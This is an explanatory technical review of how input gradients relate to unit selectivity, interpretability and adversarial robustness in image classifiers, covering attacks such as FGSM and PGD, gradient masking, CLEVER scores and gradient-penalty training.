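# Input gradients, selectivity and robustness of features in image classifiers

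## What do selectivity, sensitivity and robustness mean for a unit in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "mud turtle" or "traffic light". Most classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations with weights learned from a large set of labelled pictures. Interpretability researchers study what the individual parts of a network respond to, and robustness researchers study how much a small change to the picture can alter the result. Both use the input gradient, the rate at which a number inside the network changes as the pixels change. If the parts that people can understand also had small input gradients, then understanding a network and making it robust might be largely the same task. Whether they do is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires defining several terms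 that the literature often uses loosely.

### From pixels to a loss

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a map, called a channel, of how well the filter's pattern matches at each position. Averaging the map over all positions gives one number per channel. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call such an averaged channel a unit. Here, "unit" means either an averaged channel or a single neuron. A unit has one response, r(x), to an image x.

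A layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, then usually applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, to each sum. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a negative weighted sum therefore outputs zero, and a small enough change to the picture won't alter that. While the sum is positive, the output changes by exactly as much as the sum does. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that designers choose such functions because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and argued that the same linearity makes these networks vulnerable to attack.

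The last layer produces one score, or logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For training, the softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, normally the cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. It is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

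### Units and directions

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as a feature. If f(x) is the list of the units' responses to an image x and u is the list of weights, the direction's response is the dot product f(x)·u. A single unit is the direction with weight one on that unit and zero on all the others.

The main reason to look beyond single units, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), is polysemanticity, meaning that neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For some years, researchers disagreed about how special single units are. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that produced the strongest responses in single units with those that did so for random directions, and judged by eye that the two kinds of set were equally coherent.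 In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's responses and counted how many distinct visual concepts still matched one of the resulting directions. In the longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a complete rotation significantly reduced interpretability, both in a network trained on scenes and in one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The count is better evidence than the judgment by eye, because anyone who looks for a common theme in a set of pictures is likely to find one.

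Single units are more interpretable than random directions, but well-chosen directions may be more interpretable still. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) notes that interpretable and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer, and attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers now usually look for better directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) used dictionaries ten times as large as the layer, with 38 entries active at a time, and tested these directions, rather than the original neurons, with human participants.

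### Selective, interpretable, robust

The preferred inputs of a unit or direction are the images to which it responds most strongly. Researchers either pick them from a dataset or synthesise them by adjusting pixels until the response is high. They are also called "maximally exciting images", but usage varies. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, define the term for synthetic images and then work with images from a dataset. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found dataset images more helpful to human viewers than synthetic ones in every network where they compared the two.

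Selectivity describes how narrow the range of effective inputs is. Leavitt and Morcos measure it across classes. They take the unit's mean response to its best class, μ_max, and its mean response to all the other classes, μ_rest, and compute the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit with a mean of 3 for its best class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. A unit that carries a little information about many classes gets a low score, so the index is an imperfect guide to how informative a unit is.

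Vision scientists often use "selectivity" in a more local sense. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, examine how fast the response falls as the stimulus moves away from the preferred one. *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision* also discusses this property under the name hyperselectivity. High class selectivity doesn't require hyperselectivity. For example, a ReLU neuron that takes its input straight from the pixels responds only to the part of the image that lies along its weights, so a change at right angles to those weights doesn't affect the response, however large the change. The neuron has no hyperselectivity in those directions, but its class selectivity may be high if one class happens to match its weights.

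A unit is interpretable if people can tell what it responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. With dataset images as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with middling ones that carry almost no information, participants still scored 60.0 per cent on one network and 53.6 per cent on another, because they could use the weak examples to rule out an answer. In their own test, people click on the place in a new image where the feature is active, or describe the feature in words.

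Human tests are slow, so researchers have proposed automatic substitutes. The interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues is the average similarity between the five images that the unit responds to most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar measure that uses a large set of images and weights each one by the response it causes. Both measure how much the images resemble each other, as a proxy for whether a person would understand the unit.

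Robustness, for a unit, means that small pixel changes do little to its response. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, define a unit's adversarial sensitivity at an image as the largest change that any perturbation δ up to a given size ε can cause:

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ no longer than ε

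They average this over many images and divide by the standard deviation of the unit's responses to unperturbed images, so that a unit doesn't look more sensitive merely because its responses are larger. The classifier as a whole is robust if the correct class keeps the highest score under perturbation, even if the responses of individual units change.

Two hypothetical units show that selectivity, interpretability and robustness are different properties. The first is highly selective, responding strongly to forty photographs out of fifty thousand and not at all to the rest, but nobody can say what it responds to. The forty photographs show unrelated things, such as a suspension bridge, a wedding cake and a spaniel, and share only a faint grain from one camera's compression software, which no viewer notices. People can interpret the second unit, but it is not robust. It responds to dogs' faces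 in every ordinary photograph, so viewers predict its behaviour almost perfectly. However, its weights also happen to match a fine checkered pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain. If this pattern is added to a picture of a teapot, too faintly for the eye to see, the unit responds as strongly as it does to a dog.

Guo and colleagues found behavior similar to the dog unit's in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, a late stage of the visual system that deals with objects. For each recording site, they identified the image categories that drew the strongest and weakest responses, then perturbed images from the non-preferred categories. A perturbation with an average length of 4.0 was enough to raise the response to the level of preferred images. On the same scale, changing a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.7. At a length of 10, the sites fired about 310 times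 a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, though the perturbed images usually still did not look like anything from those categories.

### The input gradient and its length

The input gradient of a response lists its derivatives with respect to every pixel value:

∇r(x) = (∂r/∂x₁, …, ∂r/∂x_d)

If the gradient's entry for a pixel value is 2, raising that value by 0.001 raises the unit's response by about 0.002. The gradients of a class score and of the loss are defined the same way, and papers call all three "the input gradient". For example, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, use the gradient of the loss and read it loosely as a map of how much each pixel matters to the prediction. Stacking the gradients of all the outputs of a layer or network gives a matrix called the Jacobian.

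It matters which gradient a paper reports. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the loss gradient in terms of the score gradients:

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.999. The loss gradient is then one thousandth of the difference between the two score gradients, so the loss looks flat at that image even if both scores are steep.

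Comparing gradients or perturbations requires a measure of length. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. The relative size of two changes can depend heavily on the norm. Raising all 150,528 values of a picture by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, gives an L1 norm of 590, an L2 norm of 1.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.004. Turning one pixel from black to white gives norms of 3, 1.7 and 1, respectively. The two changes are about the same size in the L2 norm, but the single-pixel change is 255 times as large in the L-infinity norm. "Gradient norm" means the L1 or L2 norm of an input gradient. Leavitt and Morcos, for instance, take the L2 norm of each unit's response gradient for each image.

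### Noise, corruptions and attacks

The mildest kind of perturbation is random noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel value. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51 per cent of handwritten digits right when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made them hardly readable. Perturbations designed for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Pictures deliberately altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

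Common corruptions are closer to the changes that occur in real photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set from fifteen of them, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over such changes, whereas adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change. Leavitt and Morcos call these two kinds of change average-case and worst-case perturbations.

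The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry:

x + ε · sign(∇L)

Tiny changes to the input do damage because their effects add up. If a weighted sum over 150,528 values has weights of average size 0.01, changing each value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by 5.9. With random noise, most of the contributions cancel.

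Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) take many small signed steps, bring the picture back whenever it leaves the allowed range, and restart from random points nearby. The method also works on a single unit, with the unit's response in place of the loss. Guo and colleagues ran it on each artificial unit from 100 random starts, with 250 steps from each.

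Both attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when it is useless. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant changes none of the classifier's answers, but it drives p_y towards one and can make the computed loss gradient exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a published defence in which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel; once they scaled the scores down, the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately. This problem is called gradient masking, where gradients near the data are small or useless although a damaging perturbation exists close by. Their AutoAttack guards against it by combining four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that rescaling cannot affect; FAB, which also uses gradients; and Square Attack, which uses none. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, its robustness estimates were lower than those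 in the original papers in all but two cases, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry and colleagues state it as one optimisation inside another, where θ stands for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all allowed δ

For each batch of pictures, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the usual training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. Guo and colleagues found that individual units were also much less sensitive in adversarially trained networks. In a normally trained network, they could shift a unit's response by more than ten times its usual variation across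 images.

### The hypothesis and its parts

In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues proposed that neurons which are more interpretable "are also more robust to adversarial or noise perturbations". The supposed reason is that a meaningful direction is highly selective and, at its preferred inputs, insensitive to small changes in the image. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeats a broader suggestion, from Räuker and colleagues, that interpretability and adversarial robustness could be two sides of the same coin. The hypothesis bundles several claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

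1. Interpretable units and directions have smaller input gradients at their preferred inputs than uninterpretable ones. A correlation can test this, once there is agreement on how to measure both quantities.
2. A small gradient at an image means that no perturbation within a realistic budget changes the response much. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and an attack may reach a place where the response is steep.
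3. A small gradient also means a stable response under random noise. This could hold where worst-case robustness fails, because noise rarely points in the damaging direction.
4. Stability at preferred inputs extends to other inputs. In the macaque recordings the attacks started from images that the sites responded to least, and a low gradient at a preferred image is no protection there.
5. A classifier with stable units keeps its labels. Later layers add up the responses of many units, so small shifts in each can still produce a large shift in a class score.
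6. The connection is causal, so that making units more interpretable would make a network more robust, or the reverse. A correlation would also appear if both depended on something else, such as superposition, where, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an attack can activate many overlapping directions whose effects add up.

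## What does a gradient norm say about the effect of a perturbation?

A small input gradient at an image suggests that neither an attack nor random noise will change the response much. This assumes that the response is linear in the pixel values near the image. If it were exactly linear, the gradient alone would determine the effect of every perturbation. Real networks are only roughly linear, and the distance over which this approximation holds varies from image to image.

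### The first-order estimate

For a small perturbation δ, the first terms of a Taylor expansion give

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + ∇r(x)·δ

The dot product multiplies each pixel change by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. If δ has an L2 length of at most ε, the sum is largest when δ points along the gradient. If ε limits the L-infinity norm instead, the worst perturbation is an FGSM step on r, to which each gradient entry contributes ε times its absolute value. The largest changes are therefore:

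- L2 budget ε: about ε‖∇r‖₂
- L-infinity budget ε: about ε‖∇r‖₁

A gradient with the two entries 3 and −4 has an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7. With ε = 0.01, the worst L2 perturbation changes the response by 0.05 and the worst L-infinity perturbation by 0.07.

The norm that goes with the gradient is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, so an Lp limit pairs with the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) stated the same result for the loss and tested how far it holds. They trained networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. The average loss-gradient norm almost determined the share of images whose label an attack could change, whatever the training method. For perturbations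 this small, then, the linear term accounts for most of the damage. The result concerns averages over whole networks, and a single image or unit may behave differently.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier changes its answer when the score of another class overtakes that of the predicted class. Let g(x) be the margin, the predicted class's score minus the other one's. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by about ε‖∇g‖, so the margin reaches zero at

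distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The L2 norm gives the Euclidean distance and the L1 norm gives the L-infinity distance. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest of these ratios. The formula is exact for a linear classifier because the gradient is the same everywhere, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

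Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, apply the formula to sparse features. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums that capture most of the variation in the data. In the sparse version, only about 5 per cent of the weights in each sum are nonzero. If W is the matrix of these weights and a linear classifier with weights u takes the sums as input, the gradient of the score is Wᵀu at every image. The margin divided by the L1 or L2 norm of Wᵀu is then a certificate, meaning that no smaller perturbation can change the label.

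Steunou and colleagues argue that the zeros in W shrink both norms. But sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a smaller L2 norm, because their formulation gives every component an L2 norm of 1. A component with equal weights on all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit then has an L1 norm of 28, while one with equal weights on only 39 pixels has an L1 norm of 6.2. Sparsity should therefore help mainly against L-infinity attacks, and the experiments are consistent with this. On handwritten digits, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 pushed the ordinary PCA classifier below 80 per cent accuracy, while the sparse one stayed above 95 per cent. Under small L2 perturbations, the two did about equally well. Both classifiers had a small non-linear network on top, which the exact certificates don't cover. The certificates also hold for a given margin, which sparse features might reduce.

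### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

To first order, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s changes the response r by a sum of independent terms, one per pixel value. The standard deviation of each term is s times the absolute value of the gradient's entry for that pixel value. Variances of independent terms add, so the change in the response has standard deviation s‖∇r‖₂.

For a fair comparison, the noise and the attack should have the same length. Noise with standard deviation s on each of d pixel values has a length close to s√d. An attack of that length would change the response by s√d‖∇r‖₂, which is √d times the typical effect of the noise. This factor is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

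The L2 norm of the gradient appears in both formulas, so if two units respond linearly, the one with the smaller norm is more stable under both Gaussian noise and L2 attacks. This is the mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to be correlated.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a matching result for the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, the boundary is about √d times as far away in a random direction as in the worst one, and the same holds for a curved boundary if its curvature is small enough. They also found that if an attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace, the distance grows by a factor of √(d/m), so an attacker restricted to one per cent of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long. In tests on four networks, with subspaces as small as a hundredth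 of the full dimension, the average measured distance was within about 10 per cent of this prediction.

The relation also works in reverse, so that errors under noise reveal how close the boundary is. For a linear classifier with error rate μ under noise of standard deviation s,

distance = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example. If a classifier misjudges one per cent of the noisy versions of an image at s = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.54 away, 24 times as far. They then estimated both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to search for the nearest error, and most images fell close to the linear prediction. In their view, adversarial examples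 need no special explanation beyond the errors that these networks make in noise.

The two kinds of robustness can still differ, partly because of the choice of norm. Take two units whose gradients both have an L2 norm of 1, on an image with 3,072 pixel values. The first gradient is nonzero for only one pixel value and has an L1 norm of 1. The second is spread evenly over all of them and has an L1 norm of 55. Gaussian noise and L2 attacks affect both units equally, but an L-infinity attack changes the second unit's output 55 times as much. The L1 and L2 norms were nearly proportional across the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, so the distinction mattered little for whole networks of that kind. It may matter more for single units, since a unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

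Training can also change how noise tolerance relates to the distance to the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and adversarial training improved both, but noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the linear prediction, and its boundary was further away than its errors in noise implied.

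### Curvature and kinks

Over larger distances the gradient itself changes. Suppose the margin at an image is γ, its gradient norm is b, and its curvature nearby is at most a. Over a distance t the margin can fall by at most bt + ½at², so the label is safe up to

t = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives this bound. CLEVER is a robustness score computed from sampled gradients. With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, the linear estimate of the distance is 1. A curvature of 4 reduces the safe distance to 0.5, and a curvature of 100 reduces it to 0.13. At a curvature of 100 the gradient hardly matters, because setting it to zero would raise the safe distance only to 0.14.

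The effects of noise and attacks also depend on curvature in different ways. Noise shifts the average response by about ½s² times the sum of the curvatures along all the pixel axes, whereas an attack can follow the most curved direction. For example, two units at the peak of their response to a 32 by 32 colour image both have a gradient norm of zero, but their responses to noise and attacks can differ greatly. If the first unit's response falls away with curvature 1 in every direction, noise with s = 0.1 lowers it by 15 on average, but an attack of length 0.23 lowers it by only 0.03. If the second has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and none in the others, the same noise lowers its response by 5 on average, and the same attack lowers it by 26.

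Curvature is difficult to measure because the result depends on the directions one examines. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several planar cross-sections of the input space around one image. The decision boundary is strongly curved in some of them and straight in another, and in a plane spanned by two random directions it is very far from the image. Fawzi and colleagues supported their assumption of low curvature with pictures of planes that contained the worst perturbation and one random direction. Such planes may miss the directions in which the boundary bends most.

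ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they have no curvature within a piece, but their slope changes abruptly between pieces. For example, a ReLU neuron that takes the pixels directly as input, with weights of L2 norm 5 and a weighted sum of −0.01, has zero response and zero gradient. A perturbation of length 0.002 can bring the sum up to zero, and one of length 0.1 can raise the response to 0.49.

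Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, account for both curvature and kinks. They subtract from the margin the largest error the linear estimate can make within the perturbation budget, then divide by the gradient norm. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the nearest adversarial examples they found were 0.12 away, but the estimated error was so large that the bound was zero on average and a single gradient gave no usable guarantee.

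### Units with different scales

A gradient norm depends on the scale of the response, which is arbitrary inside a network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's response and gradient become ten times as large, but its stability does not change.

Dividing a classifier's margin by the norm of the margin's gradient removes the problem, since both grow by the same factor. A single unit has no margin, but one can divide ‖∇r‖₂ by the standard deviation of the unit's responses to unperturbed images, as Guo and colleagues do with adversarial sensitivity.

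Dividing by the standard deviation can make selective units look more sensitive. Suppose one unit has a response of 10 to one per cent of images, another has a response of 10 to half of them, and both are silent otherwise. Their standard deviations are about 1 and 5. If both have the same gradient norm at their preferred inputs, the more selective unit will look five times as sensitive after this division. Dividing by the response to the preferred input instead would make them look equal. A correlation between selectivity and gradient norm can therefore depend on the normalisation.

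### Saturation of the loss and gradient masking

The loss looks flat wherever the classifier is confident, and a linear model shows how far that can mislead. Consider a classifier with two classes, a margin of 10 at some image and a margin gradient with an L2 norm of 20. The boundary is exactly 10/20 = 0.5 away. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995, and the loss gradient is the remaining probability times the margin gradient:

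0.000045 × 20 ≈ 0.0009

Extrapolating the loss linearly from this gradient puts the boundary impossibly far away. The loss at the boundary is log 2, or about 0.69, and at a slope of 0.0009 the loss would reach that value after a distance of about 760. The distance between an entirely black and an entirely white image of 224 by 224 pixels is only 388. The extrapolation fails because the slope of the loss rises from 0.0009 to 10 on the way to the boundary, although the slope of the margin stays constant.

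Ross (2018) notes in the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary. The norm also depends on which output one differentiates. In the example, the gradient of the correct class's probability also has a norm of about 0.0009, whereas the gradient of the sum of the two log probabilities has a norm of almost 20.

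Saturation of this kind is one source of gradient masking, because an attack that follows the loss gradient can stall even though the boundary is only 0.5 away. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports an apparent example. A ten-step PGD attack on a normally trained ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, left 0.25 per cent of the images correctly classified. The loss gradient had an average L1 norm of 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. None of the images survived AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the tiny gradients had stopped PGD without protecting the images.

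The same paper calls a small gradient norm a necessary condition for adversarial robustness. It is necessary for keeping the loss stable, but a classifier whose scores change steeply with the input can still keep its label stable if its margins are large enough. A small gradient norm is also not sufficient for robustness. Finlay and Oberman point out that raising the temperature of the softmax, which means dividing the scores by a large number, shrinks both the gradients and the gap that an attack has to close, so the network becomes no more robust.

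Masking also has causes other than saturation. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, applies the term to gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it in a network. Testing with random noise is a simple check for masking because it doesn't use gradients. Ford and colleagues recommend testing every proposed defence on noisy and otherwise corrupted images, because a defence that only makes gradients vanish doesn't improve performance on them.

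### The largest gradient in a neighbourhood

A guarantee has to account for the gradient everywhere that an attack might go. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the total change in the margin is the sum of many small changes, each of them limited by the gradient at that point. It can't exceed the length of δ times the largest gradient norm on the way. Hein and Andriushchenko turned this into a theorem. For any radius R, the label is safe up to

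min( g(x) / max ‖∇g(y)‖, R ), with the maximum taken over all y within R of x

With several classes, the smallest ratio again sets the guaranteed distance. This distance is capped at R because the maximum gradient norm is taken only within that radius. A larger R raises the cap but may include regions with larger gradients, so one chooses the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. If the margin is 10 and its gradient norm is 20 at the image but reaches 40 within a distance of 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25, not the 0.5 suggested by the gradient at the image. The same argument applies to a single unit, whose response can change by at most ε times the largest gradient norm within ε of the image.

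The largest gradient norm over a region is the function's Lipschitz constant there. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) restates this relation for every pair of dual norms. A single constant for the whole input space gives poor guarantees. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. Their local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones, but they worked out their bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

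For larger networks, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the maximum gradient norm by sampling. Its score, CLEVER, uses the margin between class scores, which avoids saturation of the softmax. The method draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around an image, computes the gradient norm at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this constant.

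A true lower bound can never exceed the length of a successful attack. The CLEVER score exceeded that length for at most 4 per cent of images on two of the three ImageNet networks tested, but for up to 25 per cent on the third, Inception-v3. One possible reason is that half a million random samples can easily miss a steep region along the path of an attack. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step of length 5 moves the image only about 0.013 along any given direction, whereas the successful L2 attacks on these networks moved it between 0.2 and 0.8 on average, all in a damaging direction.

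Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample is a network that first rounds every pixel value to one of a fixed number of levels. With 255 steps between black and white, the rounding barely changes the network's behavior, but it makes the output a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients and rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing the vertical steps with very narrow ramps makes the function satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, but random samples will still almost never land on a ramp. Rounding errors inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and the score doesn't indicate when this happens.

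In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues reply that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network works and can therefore leave the rounding out when computing the gradient. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, reducing the images from 8 bits per colour to 3. With the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.10, compared with 0.14 without the reduction, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust. This resolves the staircase example when the designer knows about the staircase. However, the maximum is still sampled rather than guaranteed, and the method can't detect unintentional masking.

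## Does lowering the gradient norm make a classifier robust?

If a small gradient norm protects a classifier, training a network to have small gradients should make it robust. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the input gradient of the loss to the training objective to encourage small gradients. This gives stronger evidence than comparing trained networks, because the experimenter deliberately lowers the norm and then measures the change in robustness.

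### Double backpropagation

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the method in the early 1990s to help networks generalise to new data. In the version that Finlay and Oberman use against attacks, training minimises the average over all images of

L(x) + (λ/2) · ‖∇L(x)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm is again the dual of the one that limits the attack.

Gradient descent uses the derivative of this objective with respect to the weights, and the penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, so double backpropagation differentiates twice. The first pass goes backwards from the loss to the pixels and computes ∇L. The second goes backwards from the squared length of ∇L, through the operations of the first pass, to the weights.

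Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compare training methods by the number of passes through the network per training step. An ordinary step takes two, one forward and one backward. Double backpropagation takes five by their count. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight, because each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass. On eight V100 graphics processors, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training.

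The penalty can be seen as a linear approximation of adversarial training. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the worst loss near an image is about L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, so minimising that sum trains against the attack that would be strongest if the loss were linear. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty from a different attacker, who may use a perturbation of any length t but pays t²/(2c) for it. If the curvature of the loss is at most C, the attacker gains at most

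t‖∇L‖ + ½Ct² − t²/(2c)

The largest value of this expression is (λ/2)‖∇L‖², with λ = c/(1 − cC). With c = 0.1, λ is 0.1 for a linear loss (C = 0), 0.2 for a curvature of C = 5 and 1 for C = 9. At C = 10 the denominator reaches zero, and no penalty on the gradient limits what the attacker can gain. The method is therefore likely to work only if training also keeps the curvature low.

### The finite-difference version

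Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too expensive for large networks and replaced the squared norm with a difference between two losses:

‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is a vector of length 1 along the gradient and h is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. One ordinary backward pass finds d. A second then differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights, with d held fixed. On CIFAR-10 networks this method was about 50 per cent faster than double backpropagation. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet took about 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

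The approximation measures the average slope over the distance h, so it also penalizes a loss that is almost flat at the image but rises steeply just beyond it. Finlay and Oberman point out that this indirectly controls the error of the linear estimate, which an exact gradient penalty does not control.

They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the network with the squared L1 penalty was 41 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent for an adversarially trained network and 1 per cent for an undefended one. The regularised network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unperturbed images (91 per cent against 84) and took less than half as long to train. With perturbations of 2/255, its accuracy was 82 per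 cent, close to the 83 per cent of a network adversarially trained for perturbations of that size. One would expect the method to do better against small perturbations, because it is based on a linear approximation, which is more accurate over short distances.

For L2 attacks the order was reversed, with the nearest adversarial examples 0.81 away on average under a strong L2 penalty and 0.74 under adversarial training. However, the adversarial training had used L-infinity attacks, and the network with the penalty misclassified 20 per cent of the unperturbed images. On ImageNet, where an attack counted as successful only if the right class dropped out of the network's top five, the penalty increased the average distance from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman did not compare this with adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

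### Why adversarial training seemed better

Other early results were worse. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, trained three small networks on handwritten digits with an L1 penalty on the gradient of every class output. They then attacked the networks with FGSM, allowing each pixel value to change by 0.3. With the penalty, the best average accuracy was 46 per cent for one network, 30 for another and 6 for the third, while adversarial training reached between 95 and 99 per cent on all three. The comparison favours adversarial training, which used the same one-step attack as the test, but a defence that fails against FGSM will also fail against stronger attacks. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised the accuracy of two of the networks by one to two points and lowered that of the third by about one.

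Seck and colleagues penalised the gradient of the outputs rather than of the loss because a penalty on the loss gradient may become ineffective once the network classifies well. For example, a squared-error loss (wx − y)² with a single weight w has the derivative 2w(wx − y) with respect to x, which is zero whenever the prediction is exact, however large w is. Cross-entropy saturates in a similar way, so a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident without becoming less sensitive to its input.

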